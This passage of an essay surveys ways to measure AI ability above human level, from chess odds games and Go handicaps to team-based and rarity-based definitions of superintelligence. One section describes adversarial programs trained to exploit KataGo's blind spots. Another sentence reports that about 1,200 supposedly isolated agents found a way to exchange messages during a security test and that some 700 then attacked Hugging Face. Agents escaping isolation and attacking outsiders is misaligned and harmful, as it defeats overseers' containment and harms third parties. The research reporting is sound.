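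In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more than he lost over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2,700, eventually won by 20 points to 14 after a losing first day. Handicap games don't remove the problem of separate pools, because Leela's rating for the same games can vary by 454 points depending on which pool its opponents' ratings come from. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives Leela's performance rating at the main time limit as 2,614 using its opponents' FIDE classical ratings, 2,582 using their FIDE blitz ratings, 2,860 using their Lichess ratings and 3,036 using their Chess.com ratings.

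Odds games also measure a somewhat different skill, the ability to exploit human mistakes. A program that plays the objectively best moves with a rook missing will lose to anyone who plays well enough. The odds versions of Leela do better because they steer towards complicated positions where people make mistakes. In Jerusalem, no one given an extra rook beat Leela while playing at less than 97% accuracy, as judged by Stockfish. Results from odds games may therefore overstate or understate how much better Leela plays in general.

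In Go's standard handicap system, the weaker player places two to nine extra stones on the board before the game, and amateurs use the number of stones to define their ranks. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie after giving him two stones. Lee Sedol played his farewell match in December 2019 against the South Korean program HanDol. He won the first game with two extra stones, lost the second on equal terms and lost the third with two stones again. Two stones therefore seem to be near the right handicap between programs of that time and the best professionals, but this is based on only a few games, and whole stones are a coarse unit of measurement.

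### The rating of perfect play

Several people have tried to place perfect play, the task ceiling in chess, on the Elo scale. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan gives the most careful argument in seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025). He calls a way of playing "top-class" if it would score at least 25% on average against every possible opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. He thinks it plausible that the best engines are already top-class given plenty of time, provided they vary their moves a little so that an opponent who knows the program can't prepare a winning line.

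If Stockfish 17 scores at least 25% against any opponent, no opponent scores more than 75% against it. By the Elo formula, a 75% score corresponds to a rating lead of about 190 points, which Regan rounds to 200. Perfect play would then be rated in the 3,800s at most, and he gives 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range.

The argument is only as good as the 25%, which nobody has measured. In 2016, in the forum thread *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, Regan assumed only 10%, which allowed perfect play to be 366 points above the best engine. Other methods give very different answers:

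| Method | Rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in people's average error per move down to zero | about 3,200 to 3,400 |
| Assume that the best engines score at least 25% against anyone | 3,800s at most |
| Extend the gains that engines make when their thinking time doubles | about 4,400 to 4,800 |
| Extend the trend in how often people choose the engine's move up to 100% | above 5,000 |

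The first and last rows depend on an engine to judge play. Regan and Haworth developed a way to rate players by the quality of their moves, as judged by an engine, regardless of who won. This could in principle compare a person with a program they have never played. But the method can't measure play stronger than the engine's own. Regan rates his engine at about 3,100 to 3,200 and distrusts any estimate above 3,100 that relies on it alone. The method can therefore separate people from engines in most cases, but it can't rank the engines.

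Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess ratings have a ceiling of about 4,000, because chess is a draw with best play and a strong enough program can always hold the draw. That is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't establish a particular number. The 4,000 figure is Friedel's own estimate, and he developed the article in a conversation with ChatGPT. Two weeks later, sixteen engines were rated above 4,000 on CCRL's shuffled-start list. This doesn't refute Friedel, who was writing about ordinary chess, but it shows that a rating of 4,000 means little unless the pool of players is specified.

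If Regan is right, engines have already covered most of the distance between the best human player and perfect chess. Stockfish would be very roughly 1,000 rating points above Carlsen, with at most 200 more to gain. Level 5 would then have an upper limit in chess, and a scale that kept adding levels above it would eventually have no stronger play to measure.

### People who beat a superhuman Go program

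Elo ratings assume that strength is a single number, so a player who usually beats the champion will also usually beat the players the champion beats. This assumption has failed badly in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to defeat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that make it superhuman.

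A 97% score would put the attackers about 600 rating points above KataGo, but they don't play Go well. They win by provoking KataGo into serious blunders, and ordinary amateurs can beat them. KataGo easily beats those amateurs. Each of the three beats one of the others, as in rock, paper, scissors, so no set of three ratings can fit all the results.

Wang and colleagues report that human experts also learned to exploit the weakness without a computer's help and could consistently beat superhuman programs, including some the attack was not designed for. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo in early 2023.

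Fixing this weakness has proved hard. KataGo's developers trained it on games of this kind, but Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tried three defences, one of which used a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The researchers wanted a program that makes no mistakes a person could easily correct and that an attacker trained with little compute can't reliably beat. Some defences stopped the original attackers, but new attackers beat all the defended programs. Go should be a favourable case for defence, because in a game with one winner and one loser, a program gives up nothing by becoming harder to trick.

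*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* distinguishes average-case from worst-case performance, and the threshold "outperforms 100% of humans" could refer to either. KataGo is far above any person on average, but it loses to the person best prepared to beat it. Under a strict head-to-head reading, it would be at Level 4, ranked below everyone who knows the trick. It would have dropped to that level only in 2022, when the weakness was found, even though the weakness already existed.

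The 2023 ladder most naturally refers to average performance, since a percentile ranks people by how well they do a task, and knowing one program's flaw isn't the same as being good at Go. But a program's average depends on its opponents. If every professional learned the trick, KataGo's results against them would collapse. The average matters most for a program that teaches Go, while the worst case matters more for one that plays for prize money against anyone who enters. Testers can't establish the worst case by having the program beat champions, because the opponent who would win may not have started looking for the flaw yet.

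## Comparing a system with groups of people and longer working times

Testers can also use handicaps outside games by giving the human side more people or more time. A system that beats the best lawyer in an afternoon might lose to ten lawyers who have a month. The size of the team and the time it needs to match the system show how far ahead the system is, even if no single person can compete with it.

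### Time and people as a grid

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A 1-second AGI can recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A 1-hour AGI can also sit exams and diagnose patients, and a 1-day AGI can negotiate business deals and review scientific papers. A 1-month AGI can write an operating system or become proficient in a new field. Ngo thinks a 1-year AGI would beat people at "basically everything".

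The time limit applies only to the experts. Ngo ignores how long the AI takes and how much computing it uses, because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a tiny share of the world's computers.

Varying only how long people have to work can distinguish some degrees of ability above human level. Ngo expects the first system that matches experts given 100 hours to be far better than any person at tasks that take one hour.

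Ngo then adds a second number, *n*. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. This standard is stricter than beating most experts, because even a (t,1)-AGI has to beat every individual. A (t,1)-AGI is therefore roughly Level 5 of the 2023 ladder with a time limit. Larger values of *n* go beyond Level 5. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which outperforms everyone alive working together for a year.

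The grid below shows what some of these groups might do. The one-person examples for an hour, a month and a year follow Ngo, and most of the others are only illustrations.

| People | 1 hour | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sit an exam | write a large program | nearly any one-person project | prove a famous conjecture |
| 5 | discuss a difficult diagnosis | make a short film | start a company | run a small laboratory |
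| 30,000 | search satellite images for a lost ship | transcribe a national archive | design an airliner | advance a whole research field |
| 8 billion | check every page of an encyclopedia | label every galaxy in a sky survey | Ngo's superintelligence | a decade of human thought |

A system that beats the group in one cell should also beat the groups above it and to its left, because a well-run team can leave spare members idle or stop early. When one group has more people and the other has more time, neither is always harder to beat. A system that beats 30,000 people working for a month might lose to five people working for ten years, or the reverse. A single list of levels would have to leave out either group size or working time.

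Commenters on Ngo's post pointed out that working time leaves out earlier study. A chess grandmaster can pick a strong move in one second, but only because of years of practice. One commenter added that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of lidar, a device that measures distance with lasers, might each take a person a month. He expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought language models couldn't design the lidar without new algorithms.

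Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think. He also argued that a good month-long summary needs more original thought than the objection implies. Still, the objection weakens the grid as a scale, because a system could belong in different columns for different kinds of work, much as it can have different percentiles on different tasks.

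### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

The June 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues requires an ASI to reliably outperform, on virtually all tasks, hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. Each group works on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. The ASI must outperform them in a tenth of the time or less.

If the group has 30,000 people, its ten years amount to

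30,000 people × 10 years = 300,000 person-years

or about 7,500 careers of 40 years each. The system has at most one year to do better. Ngo's version of superintelligence has to beat 8 billion person-years, about 27,000 times as much labour, but its human opponents have only one year on the calendar. His bar is probably the higher one for work that many people can share, while ten years could matter more in research where each step depends on the last.

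Genewein and colleagues compare their group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Some real projects have been larger, such as NASA's Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people at its peak, though most weren't experts working on one intellectual problem. A system that only just qualified as an ASI might therefore still fall short of what a determined government could organise.

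The AI side of the comparison can also be a group, since a single ASI might consist of millions of copies. The human standard is the best that people could hypothetically achieve, whether through the best individual or a team of the ideal size, so allowing larger teams can never lower it.

People become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a bar set by human performance keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match any ASI by building one and using it, like a chess player who copies Stockfish's moves. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting the group to ten years and the technology of 2010, which they consider too little to build an ASI. That fits the historical record, since AI researchers did not build one between 2010 and 2020, even with steadily improving computers.

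The bar can move quickly if a system is compared with "mathematicians using their normal tools." According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a page from a research institute that tracks AI progress, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. The comparison would have changed a good deal over that summer.

The 2010 date also has odd effects. Chess programs were already stronger than any person in 2010, so an ASI would have to beat a 2010 program that thousands of experts had spent ten years improving. For predicting protein structures, the group might build something like AlphaFold, since real researchers had done so by 2020. AlphaFold is at Level 5 on the 2023 ladder, but by this standard it might only match people at that task.

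Genewein and colleagues also consider, but reject, a "human obsolescence" definition, which calls a system an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. If adding people makes no difference, the people can't be better than the system, because a well-run group could always ignore the system and do the work itself. This bar is higher than outperforming people, since a system can do that and still benefit from their help. It may be much higher if people can use AI to extend their own abilities far beyond today's.

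They reject the definition mostly because it invites a misunderstanding. Even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, somebody would still have to decide which results were worth having. That is a fair objection to the name, but the test is more practical than a comparison with a large group. A tester could easily compare a chess program with the same program assisted by a grandmaster, whereas nobody can assemble 30,000 experts for ten years. However, the test couldn't distinguish between two systems that people could no longer help at all.

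Genewein's later essay, *What comes after AGI?* (November 2026), describes an ASI more loosely, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, as a system that consistently outperforms large teams of specialists on tasks that take people years. He estimates that the number of AI agents people can run might grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold within a decade, even allowing for physical and economic limits. With thousandfold growth, a company that could run 30 human-level agents at the start could run 30,000 by 2030, as many as there are people in the human group above.

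Genewein thinks that running more agents at greater speed might be enough for some forms of superintelligence, an idea close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence. He doesn't think speed and numbers would guarantee every ability an ASI needs, and he expects coordination losses to grow with the number of agents.

### Organisations as the standard

OpenAI's scale also ends with a group of people. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes five stages that the company presented to its staff in July 2024:

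1. Chatbots that hold a conversation.
2. Systems that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents that can take actions.
4. AI that can aid in invention.
5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI reportedly placed itself at the first stage, close to the second. The stages describe different kinds of activity, so they don't show how well a system performs within each one. The last stage also doesn't specify the size of the organisation, which could be a bakery with five staff or a company with 300,000. These would be in very different rows of Ngo's grid. A system could also do an organisation's work without doing it better than the organisation does.

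Goldman asks where AGI and ASI belong on this scale, since it uses neither term. She notes that OpenAI has described ASI as more intelligent than all humans put together. That is close to Ngo's threshold and far above the level of most organisations, so ASI would seem to need a sixth stage.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give a mathematical account of how a team can beat a system that is better than each of its members. It is an economic model of firms that employ people and AI. In its simplest example, the work needs both coding and writing, and a weakness in either one drags down the whole:

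competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse skills. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at both has a competence of 3, so it outperforms each person working alone but does worse than the team. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage "mosaic intelligence".

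They then distinguish a *supercompetent* AI from a *superintelligent* one. A supercompetent AI is better than every person at every productive skill, so in this example it needs more than 9 at both coding and writing. A superintelligent AI must dominate every possible mix of people, including in *coordination*, the ability to work well with others. A team's average skill can't exceed that of its best member, so a supercompetent AI beats every mix of people at coding and writing, and the two definitions differ only in coordination.

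Coordination matters because it determines how well a team grows. In the example,

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

where *m* is the number of workers and *c* is their average coordination. The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which soon levels off. The third is the cost of keeping everyone informed, which keeps growing if *c* is below 1. The coders and writers in the example have a *c* of 0.75. Applying the formula to larger and larger teams gives these results:

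| Team | Output per worker |
|---|---|
| one coder | 3.6 |
| 3 coders and 3 writers | 13.8 |
| 6 coders and 6 writers | 13.2 |
| 50 coders and 50 writers | 8.9 |
| 5,000 coders and 5,000 writers | 2.9 |

Suppose that a supercompetent AI has a skill of 10 at both tasks and coordinates as well as these people do. One copy produces about 20, more than five times as much as the lone coder. The team of six produces 83, far more than one copy, but six copies produce about 165. Whether the AI "outperforms people" therefore depends on how many copies are compared with how many people.

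If an AI's coordination is above 1, each additional copy makes the others more productive, and output per worker rises without limit. Imas and colleagues call such an AI *supercooperative*, but nobody knows whether AI will cross that threshold. Imas and colleagues chose the formula to make their example concrete and don't offer its results as forecasts, so the figures illustrate how team size could matter but don't estimate the size of the effect.

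### A contest with teams of mathematicians

People have compared AI with groups on a much smaller scale. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports a 2025 contest on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. About forty strong undergraduates and specialists met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini worked on the same problems.

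| Who | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Weakest teams | 13% |
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini | 22% |
| Strongest teams | 26% |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% |

The pooled score counts a problem as solved if at least one team solved it. The AI beat the average team but lost to the pooled teams, which solved eight problems to its five. By Ngo's standard it also didn't beat groups of five, because a (t,n)-AGI must beat *any* group of that size and the strongest teams solved six. The differences are small, at one problem and three problems.

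Epoch AI's best guess for people's score in this contest is 20–30%, a range that includes the AI's score. It thinks the average score probably understates what people can do, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields. The pooled score probably overstates it, because pooling gives people eight attempts at each problem and the AI only one. A real group of forty would also have to choose which of its conflicting answers to submit, although it could save time by dividing up the problems.

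Adjusting for the mix of easy and hard problems in the full collection raises the human estimates to about 30% for the average team and 52% for the pooled teams. Epoch AI doubts this adjustment because it also predicts 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full collection.

The result also depends on the time limit. The AI took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem, while survey respondents spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI expects people would have improved substantially with more time. On Ngo's grid, the contest covers groups of 5 and 40 people working for half a day, and the result might reverse in the one-month column.

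AI scores have risen a lot since then. In 2025 Epoch AI expected AI to pass even the higher human estimates by the end of that year. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of Tier 4, a harder set of FrontierMath problems that wasn't part of the contest. A score near 100% on harder problems would probably beat a human score of either 19% or 35% on the contest, so it hardly matters now which figure is right. But the test can no longer show how large a team or how much time people would need to catch up.

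The 2025 result is also less certain than it looked. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The contest had only 23 problems, so a few wrong answers in the key could have changed who won.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Adding people helps only if they can share the work. Suppose a project would take one expert 100 years, and 10 of those years consist of steps that must happen in order. If the rest divides perfectly, the project takes

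10 + 90/*n* years

with *n* experts. Ten experts need 19 years, 100 need 10.9, and 30,000 need just over 10. On this project, a system that can beat 100 experts has almost beaten 30,000.

Ngo thinks very long projects can almost always be split into parts that don't require anyone to know the whole. His example of a long project is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles worked on it for about seven years, mostly alone, and then spent another year repairing a gap with Richard Taylor's help. Other mathematicians could have worked on the separate parts once these were identified, but identifying them was arguably the hardest step. If so, more people would have helped much less than the grid suggests.

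In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in a chess game against Garry Kasparov. They had a day for each move and advice from strong young players. Kasparov won, so a group within the size range Genewein and colleagues have in mind was still weaker than one person.

They would reply that a crowd of voters isn't a "well-coordinated" group, and that their bar always includes the best individual. This protects the definition but makes the bar harder to observe, because a real group's performance shows only the minimum an ideal group could achieve.

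Groups of AI agents have trouble coordinating too, which matters if the ASI is a group. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which teams of agents failed at 41–87% of their tasks, and in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. They also cite a case from July 2026, when roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a security test. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents didn't carry out their assigned tasks. But it is also evidence that large numbers of agents can work together, although in this case they did something nobody wanted.

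No one can run the comparison that defines an ASI. At $100,000 per person-year, 300,000 person-years would cost $30 billion for a single task, and an ASI has to outperform the experts at virtually all tasks. The experts would also have to work without anything they had learned since 2010. The nearest practical substitute might be to train an AI only on material from before 2011, give it a problem that was unsolved then, and compare its results with what the field had achieved by 2020. Such a system would have much less to learn from than today's models, so a poor result wouldn't reveal much about them.

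Comparing a system with larger groups extends the scale well beyond the best person, but the scale can't separate systems that outperform all 8 billion people working together. Giving people more time doesn't extend it indefinitely either, because the more time they have, the more likely they are to build a system as good as the one under test, and the comparison is then between two AI systems. The ten-year limit prevents this, so it also limits how far the scale can go. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical upper limit to intelligence, but they define it without reference to people.

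## Using differences between people as a unit

The gap between the median professional and the best one can also serve as a unit for measuring AI performance beyond the best human. For example, testers can ask whether an AI is as far ahead of the best programmer as that programmer is ahead of the median one, or twice as far.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts how fast AI might improve once it takes over AI research, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that leads the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A "superintelligent AI researcher" has the same double lead in AI research alone, measured against the researchers at a leading AI company. One step below ASI is a system at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the bottom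 edge of Level 5 in the general column. Using the gap between the best humans and the median professional as a unit therefore distinguishes degrees of superhuman ability, which percentiles can't do. The choice of two gaps is arbitrary, and testers could add levels at three or ten.

### Twice the gap on three scales

Suppose the median professional takes 60 minutes to find a certain kind of software bug, the best person takes 20, and an AI system takes 5. Whether the AI is superintelligent at this task depends on how the tester records the result.

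| Scale | Median | Best person | AI | Best person's lead | AI's lead | AI's lead ÷ best person's lead | Twice the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per bug | 60 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 15 | 0.4 | no |
| Bugs per hour | 1 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | yes |
| Doublings of speed (base-2 logarithm) | 0 | 1.58 | 3.58 | 1.58 | 2 | 1.3 | no |

Measured in minutes, no system could qualify, because it would have to beat the best person by 80 minutes at a job that takes her 20. Measured in bugs per hour, the bar is 7, or just under 9 minutes per bug. On the logarithmic scale, it is 27 bugs per hour, or about 2 minutes per bug. All three scales give the same ranking, but they are different interval scales in Stevens's sense.

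Taking logarithms has the advantage that times and speeds give the same result, but it only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, which exam marks usually lack.

The AI Futures Project has changed scales. In April 2025, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the group's *AI 2027* scenario, measured the gap on a logarithmic scale. Its definition contains two different rules. Under the first, the AI's lead over the top researcher must be "2 doublings more" than the top researcher's lead over the median. Under the second, it must be "2x greater in log space". If the top researcher is 8 times as good as the median, which is three doublings, the AI has to be 32 times as good as the top researcher under the first rule and 64 times under the second. The forecast's later arithmetic squares the ratio between top and median, which fits the second rule.

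They also use these units for longer distances, estimating that the step from a superintelligent AI researcher to ASI is about 1.5 times the step from an AI that equals the best human researcher to a superintelligent one, with an 80% range of 0.3 to 7.5. They use that figure to estimate how long human researchers would need to make the step to ASI without help from AI. The median is 95 years, with an 80% range of 2.4 to a million years. Assumptions about diminishing returns account for part of that range, but the unit doesn't narrow it much. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* describes the argument for this step as uninterpretable, and gives the sizing of one advance as "half" of another as an example of the confusion.

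### How rare a person would have to be

By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had replaced logarithms with rarity. A tester would proceed as follows:

1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from whatever process produced the real group, for example from parallel Earths.
2. Find the AI's percentile in that imaginary group.
3. Convert the percentile to standard deviations on a bell curve, so that the 99th percentile becomes 2.33.
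4. Call the AI superintelligent if its distance above the best real person, in these units, is twice the best person's distance above the median.

Since the median is zero, the AI has to reach three times the best person's value. Minutes, speeds and logarithms all give the same percentile, so the rule fixes the problem with the bug-finding example. It also raises the ceiling of the scale, because an unlimited group can contain people far better than anyone alive.

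The hard part is then finding the percentile. On a bell curve, about one person in 780 billion is at least seven standard deviations above the average, which means an IQ of 205 or higher on the usual scale. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, so the chance that any of them reached that level is roughly one in seven. No test could confirm that the bell curve still holds that far from the average.

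The definition sets the bar well past seven standard deviations above the average. In a company of 1,000 researchers, the best one is at about 3.2, so a superintelligent AI researcher has to be at 9.6, a level that one person in 2.5 billion trillion would reach. At a company of 100, the bar drops to about 7.5. An AI could therefore lose its superintelligent status because its developer hired more researchers. For ASI, the project avoids this by fixing the population. Its median professional is the median of everyone who has taken the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as if all of them had trained for the task. This makes the bar the same for large and small professions, but nobody can observe such a population.

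If performance doesn't follow a bell curve, the numbers change greatly. The table compares three shapes, each with a median output of 10 units a year. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 3. In the exponential distribution, the number of people falls by the same proportion with every extra unit of output. In the power law, doubling the output cuts the number of people who reach it to an eighth. The middle columns use the same percentile for the best of 1,000 people in every row.

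| Shape of performance | Best of 1,000 people | Output that makes an AI superintelligent | People at least 7 standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 20 | 39 | 1 in 780 billion |
| Exponential | 105 | about 710 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Power law | 90 | about 108 million | 1 in 430 |

A tester with 1,000 people would have trouble distinguishing the exponential from the power law, since the best performers produce 105 and 90 units respectively. But the bar for superintelligence is about 150,000 times higher under the power law. If the tail were slightly heavier, so that doubling the output cut the number of people who reach it by a factor of four or less, the standard deviation would be infinite. The standard deviation measured in any real sample would then keep growing as the tester added people, so "seven standard deviations" would have no stable value.

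Heavy tails seem to be common, at least in what people produce. In "The Best and the Rest" (2012), the management scholars Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis examined 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In 94% of the samples, a power law fitted counts of things like publications, award nominations and election wins better than a bell curve did. A few people produced a large share of the total, and most were below the average.

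James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in 2014 that much of this comes from how performance is measured. Most researchers never publish in the top journals in a given period, so counting those papers puts most people at zero, however much their abilities differ. Samples of professional athletes leave out people who never made the team. Beck and his colleagues found that performance is closer to a bell curve when the measure covers the whole job and everyone who does it. In 2017 Harry Joo, Aguinis and Kyle Bradley also moved away from the pure power law, when they compared more shapes on 229 samples and found that an exponential-type tail was the likeliest in about 75% of them.

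The replies make the "108 million" row less likely, but they don't show that output follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis could be right about output while Beck and his colleagues are right about ability, since small differences in ability can lead to large differences in output when success brings more opportunities, as when an actor who gets a good role is more likely to get the next one. A tester who grades an AI by rarity therefore has to decide whether to count its papers or judge the quality of its work, because the distributions of people on those two measures have differently shaped tails. I think no available data could settle a claim about 9.6 standard deviations on either measure.

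### How wide the human range is

Even if everyone agreed on the scale, the unit would only be as large as the differences between people. In tic-tac-toe, the unit is zero. If the best person at a task is 5% faster than the median, a system 15% faster than the median would count as superintelligent at that task, though hardly anyone would notice the difference.

Chess shows how much the choice of median matters. If the median professional is a grandmaster rated 2,500, the gap to Magnus Carlsen's 2,804 is 304 points and the bar for superintelligence is 3,412. Stockfish, rated 3,792 in a separate pool, is probably past it. If the median is a keen club player rated 1,600, the gap is 1,204 points and the bar rises to 5,212. Kenneth Regan's reasonable range for perfect play ends at 4,000, so no program could reach that bar. The project's own median, based on millions of SAT takers trained for the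 task, would be somewhere in between. If it put the bar out of reach, chess would have to be one of the exceptions allowed by "virtually" in "virtually all cognitive tasks".

AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to measure the range of human ability by how long AI took to cross it. In studies from about 2020, it estimated that programs needed roughly 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman play in chess, 38 years in checkers and more than 30 in Go. In ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, software needed only about three years to get from untrained to trained human performance. People differ enormously in chess skill, but in naming what is in a photograph they differ mostly in whether they have learned the categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog.

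These times are only a rough guide to the width of the human range, because they also depend on how fast computers improved and how hard people worked on each problem. The data end before the current language models, and they cover the range from beginner or untrained person to expert, which is wider than the range from median professional to best. Still, the AI Futures Project uses historical data of this kind to estimate how quickly AI gains "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments, so the width of the human range directly affects its forecasts.

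For AI research, the evidence is an informal survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median of eight answers was 6.25 times, and 3.25 times for the choice of experiments alone. By the logarithmic rule, a superintelligent researcher would then be about 39 times as good as the best human researcher overall, or about 11 times as good at choosing experiments. Eight friends' guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this weakness in their surveys generally. A company's speed also isn't quite the same as one researcher's skill.

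The size of this unit also depends on the comparison group. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median machine-learning professional is only a little better than the weakest researcher at a leading AI company. If that weakest researcher is as far below the company's median as the best researcher is above it, widening the group from the company to the whole field nearly doubles the gap between the median and the best. The bar for choosing experiments would then rise from about 11 times the best human towards 110 times. They add that the company's range may not be symmetrical, because companies don't hire people below a certain standard.

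The philosopher David Chalmers used a much larger unit in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He calls a system *AI* if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++* if it is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. AI+ resembles the bottom of the ASI level on the 2023 scale, and AI++ is far above that point.

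Using a mouse as the reference point avoids having to find the median professional, but no scale gives informative scores to both a mouse and a physicist. A mouse gets zero on nearly every test people have written for each other. Neuron counts can be compared, but the result depends on whether the distance is treated as a difference or a ratio. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Adding the difference again puts AI++ at about 172 billion, while multiplying by the same ratio puts it at roughly 100 trillion. An African elephant has more than 250 billion neurons, which is enough for AI++ by addition.

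Chalmers argues that a system more intelligent than its makers could build one more intelligent still, and that repeating this would eventually lead to systems far more intelligent than people. His argument doesn't require an exact measure of "far". He also recognises that intelligence may have no single measure, and restates the argument for any capacity that helps a system build others with more of that capacity.

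People disagree about how many human gaps fit into one mouse gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and the village idiot. If he is right, AI++ is vastly more demanding than a double lead over the best professional, and an AI that reached ordinary human ability would soon pass the best people. Programs took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, checkers and Go, which is evidence against his view, at least for narrow skills. But Yudkowsky was writing about general intelligence, and beginners at those games are adults with human brains who differ from the champions mostly in how much they have practiced.

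### A margin over teams of experts

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) gives a formula for the margin that testers could calculate from ordinary results. The scale's top level, superintelligence, requires an AI to beat teams of experts on every family of related tasks, under the same conditions and price limits. Testers may use the best existing software in place of the experts, in which case the margin no longer compares the AI with people.

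Every task gets a quality score between 0 and 1. For each family,

margin = (AI's average score − experts' average score) ÷ (*s*/√*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the AI and the experts, and *n* is the number of tasks in the family. Chojecki suggests a cut-off of 2, which corresponds to the usual 95% standard in statistics.

The √*n* makes this a measure of confidence. If an AI's lead stays the same and the tester adds tasks, *s*/√*n* shrinks and the margin grows:

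| Average lead | *s* | Tasks | Margin | Passes the cut-off of 2? | Lead ÷ *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 25 | 0.5 | no | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 900 | 3.0 | yes | 0.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 5 | 1.5 | no | 0.7 |

The AI with a lead of 0.01 fails the test with 25 tasks and passes with 900, though it is no better. The AI that leads by 0.20 fails because the tester used only five tasks, the smallest family Chojecki allows. A margin of 10 would show that the AI is almost certainly better than the experts, but not whether its lead is large enough to matter.

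The formula works well as a test of whether the AI is better at all. An AI that only equalled the experts would pass in any one family about one time in forty, and would be very unlikely to pass in all of them by luck. Chojecki also sets other conditions for superintelligence, including low costs, good coordination between agents and continuing self-improvement, so the definition doesn't depend on the margin alone. The paper also proves that a system at a lower level will reach superintelligence in finite time, but the proof assumes that the system's margins keep growing until they pass the cut-off.

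The last column drops the √*n*, so it doesn't grow as testers add tasks. It still doesn't express the AI's lead in units of differences between people, because *s* measures how much the AI's advantage varies from task to task. An AI that beats the experts by exactly 0.01 on every task has an *s* of zero, so both formulas give it an infinite margin. Also, when scores stop at 1 and the experts average 0.95, no AI can lead by more than 0.05.

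To express the lead in units of differences between people, a tester would have to divide it by the spread in scores among many expert teams doing the same tasks. Chojecki's formula uses only the teams' average, which is much easier to obtain.

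## Scales built on the difficulty of tasks

Testers can also rank systems by the hardest questions they answer, without measuring how people differ from one another. A question that no person can solve can still show which of two AI systems is stronger, if one usually solves it and the other rarely does. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. Psychologists call it item response theory, where an "item" is a test question.

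### Two systems above the best person

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. Every test-taker has an ability and every question has a difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance that a test-taker gets a question right is

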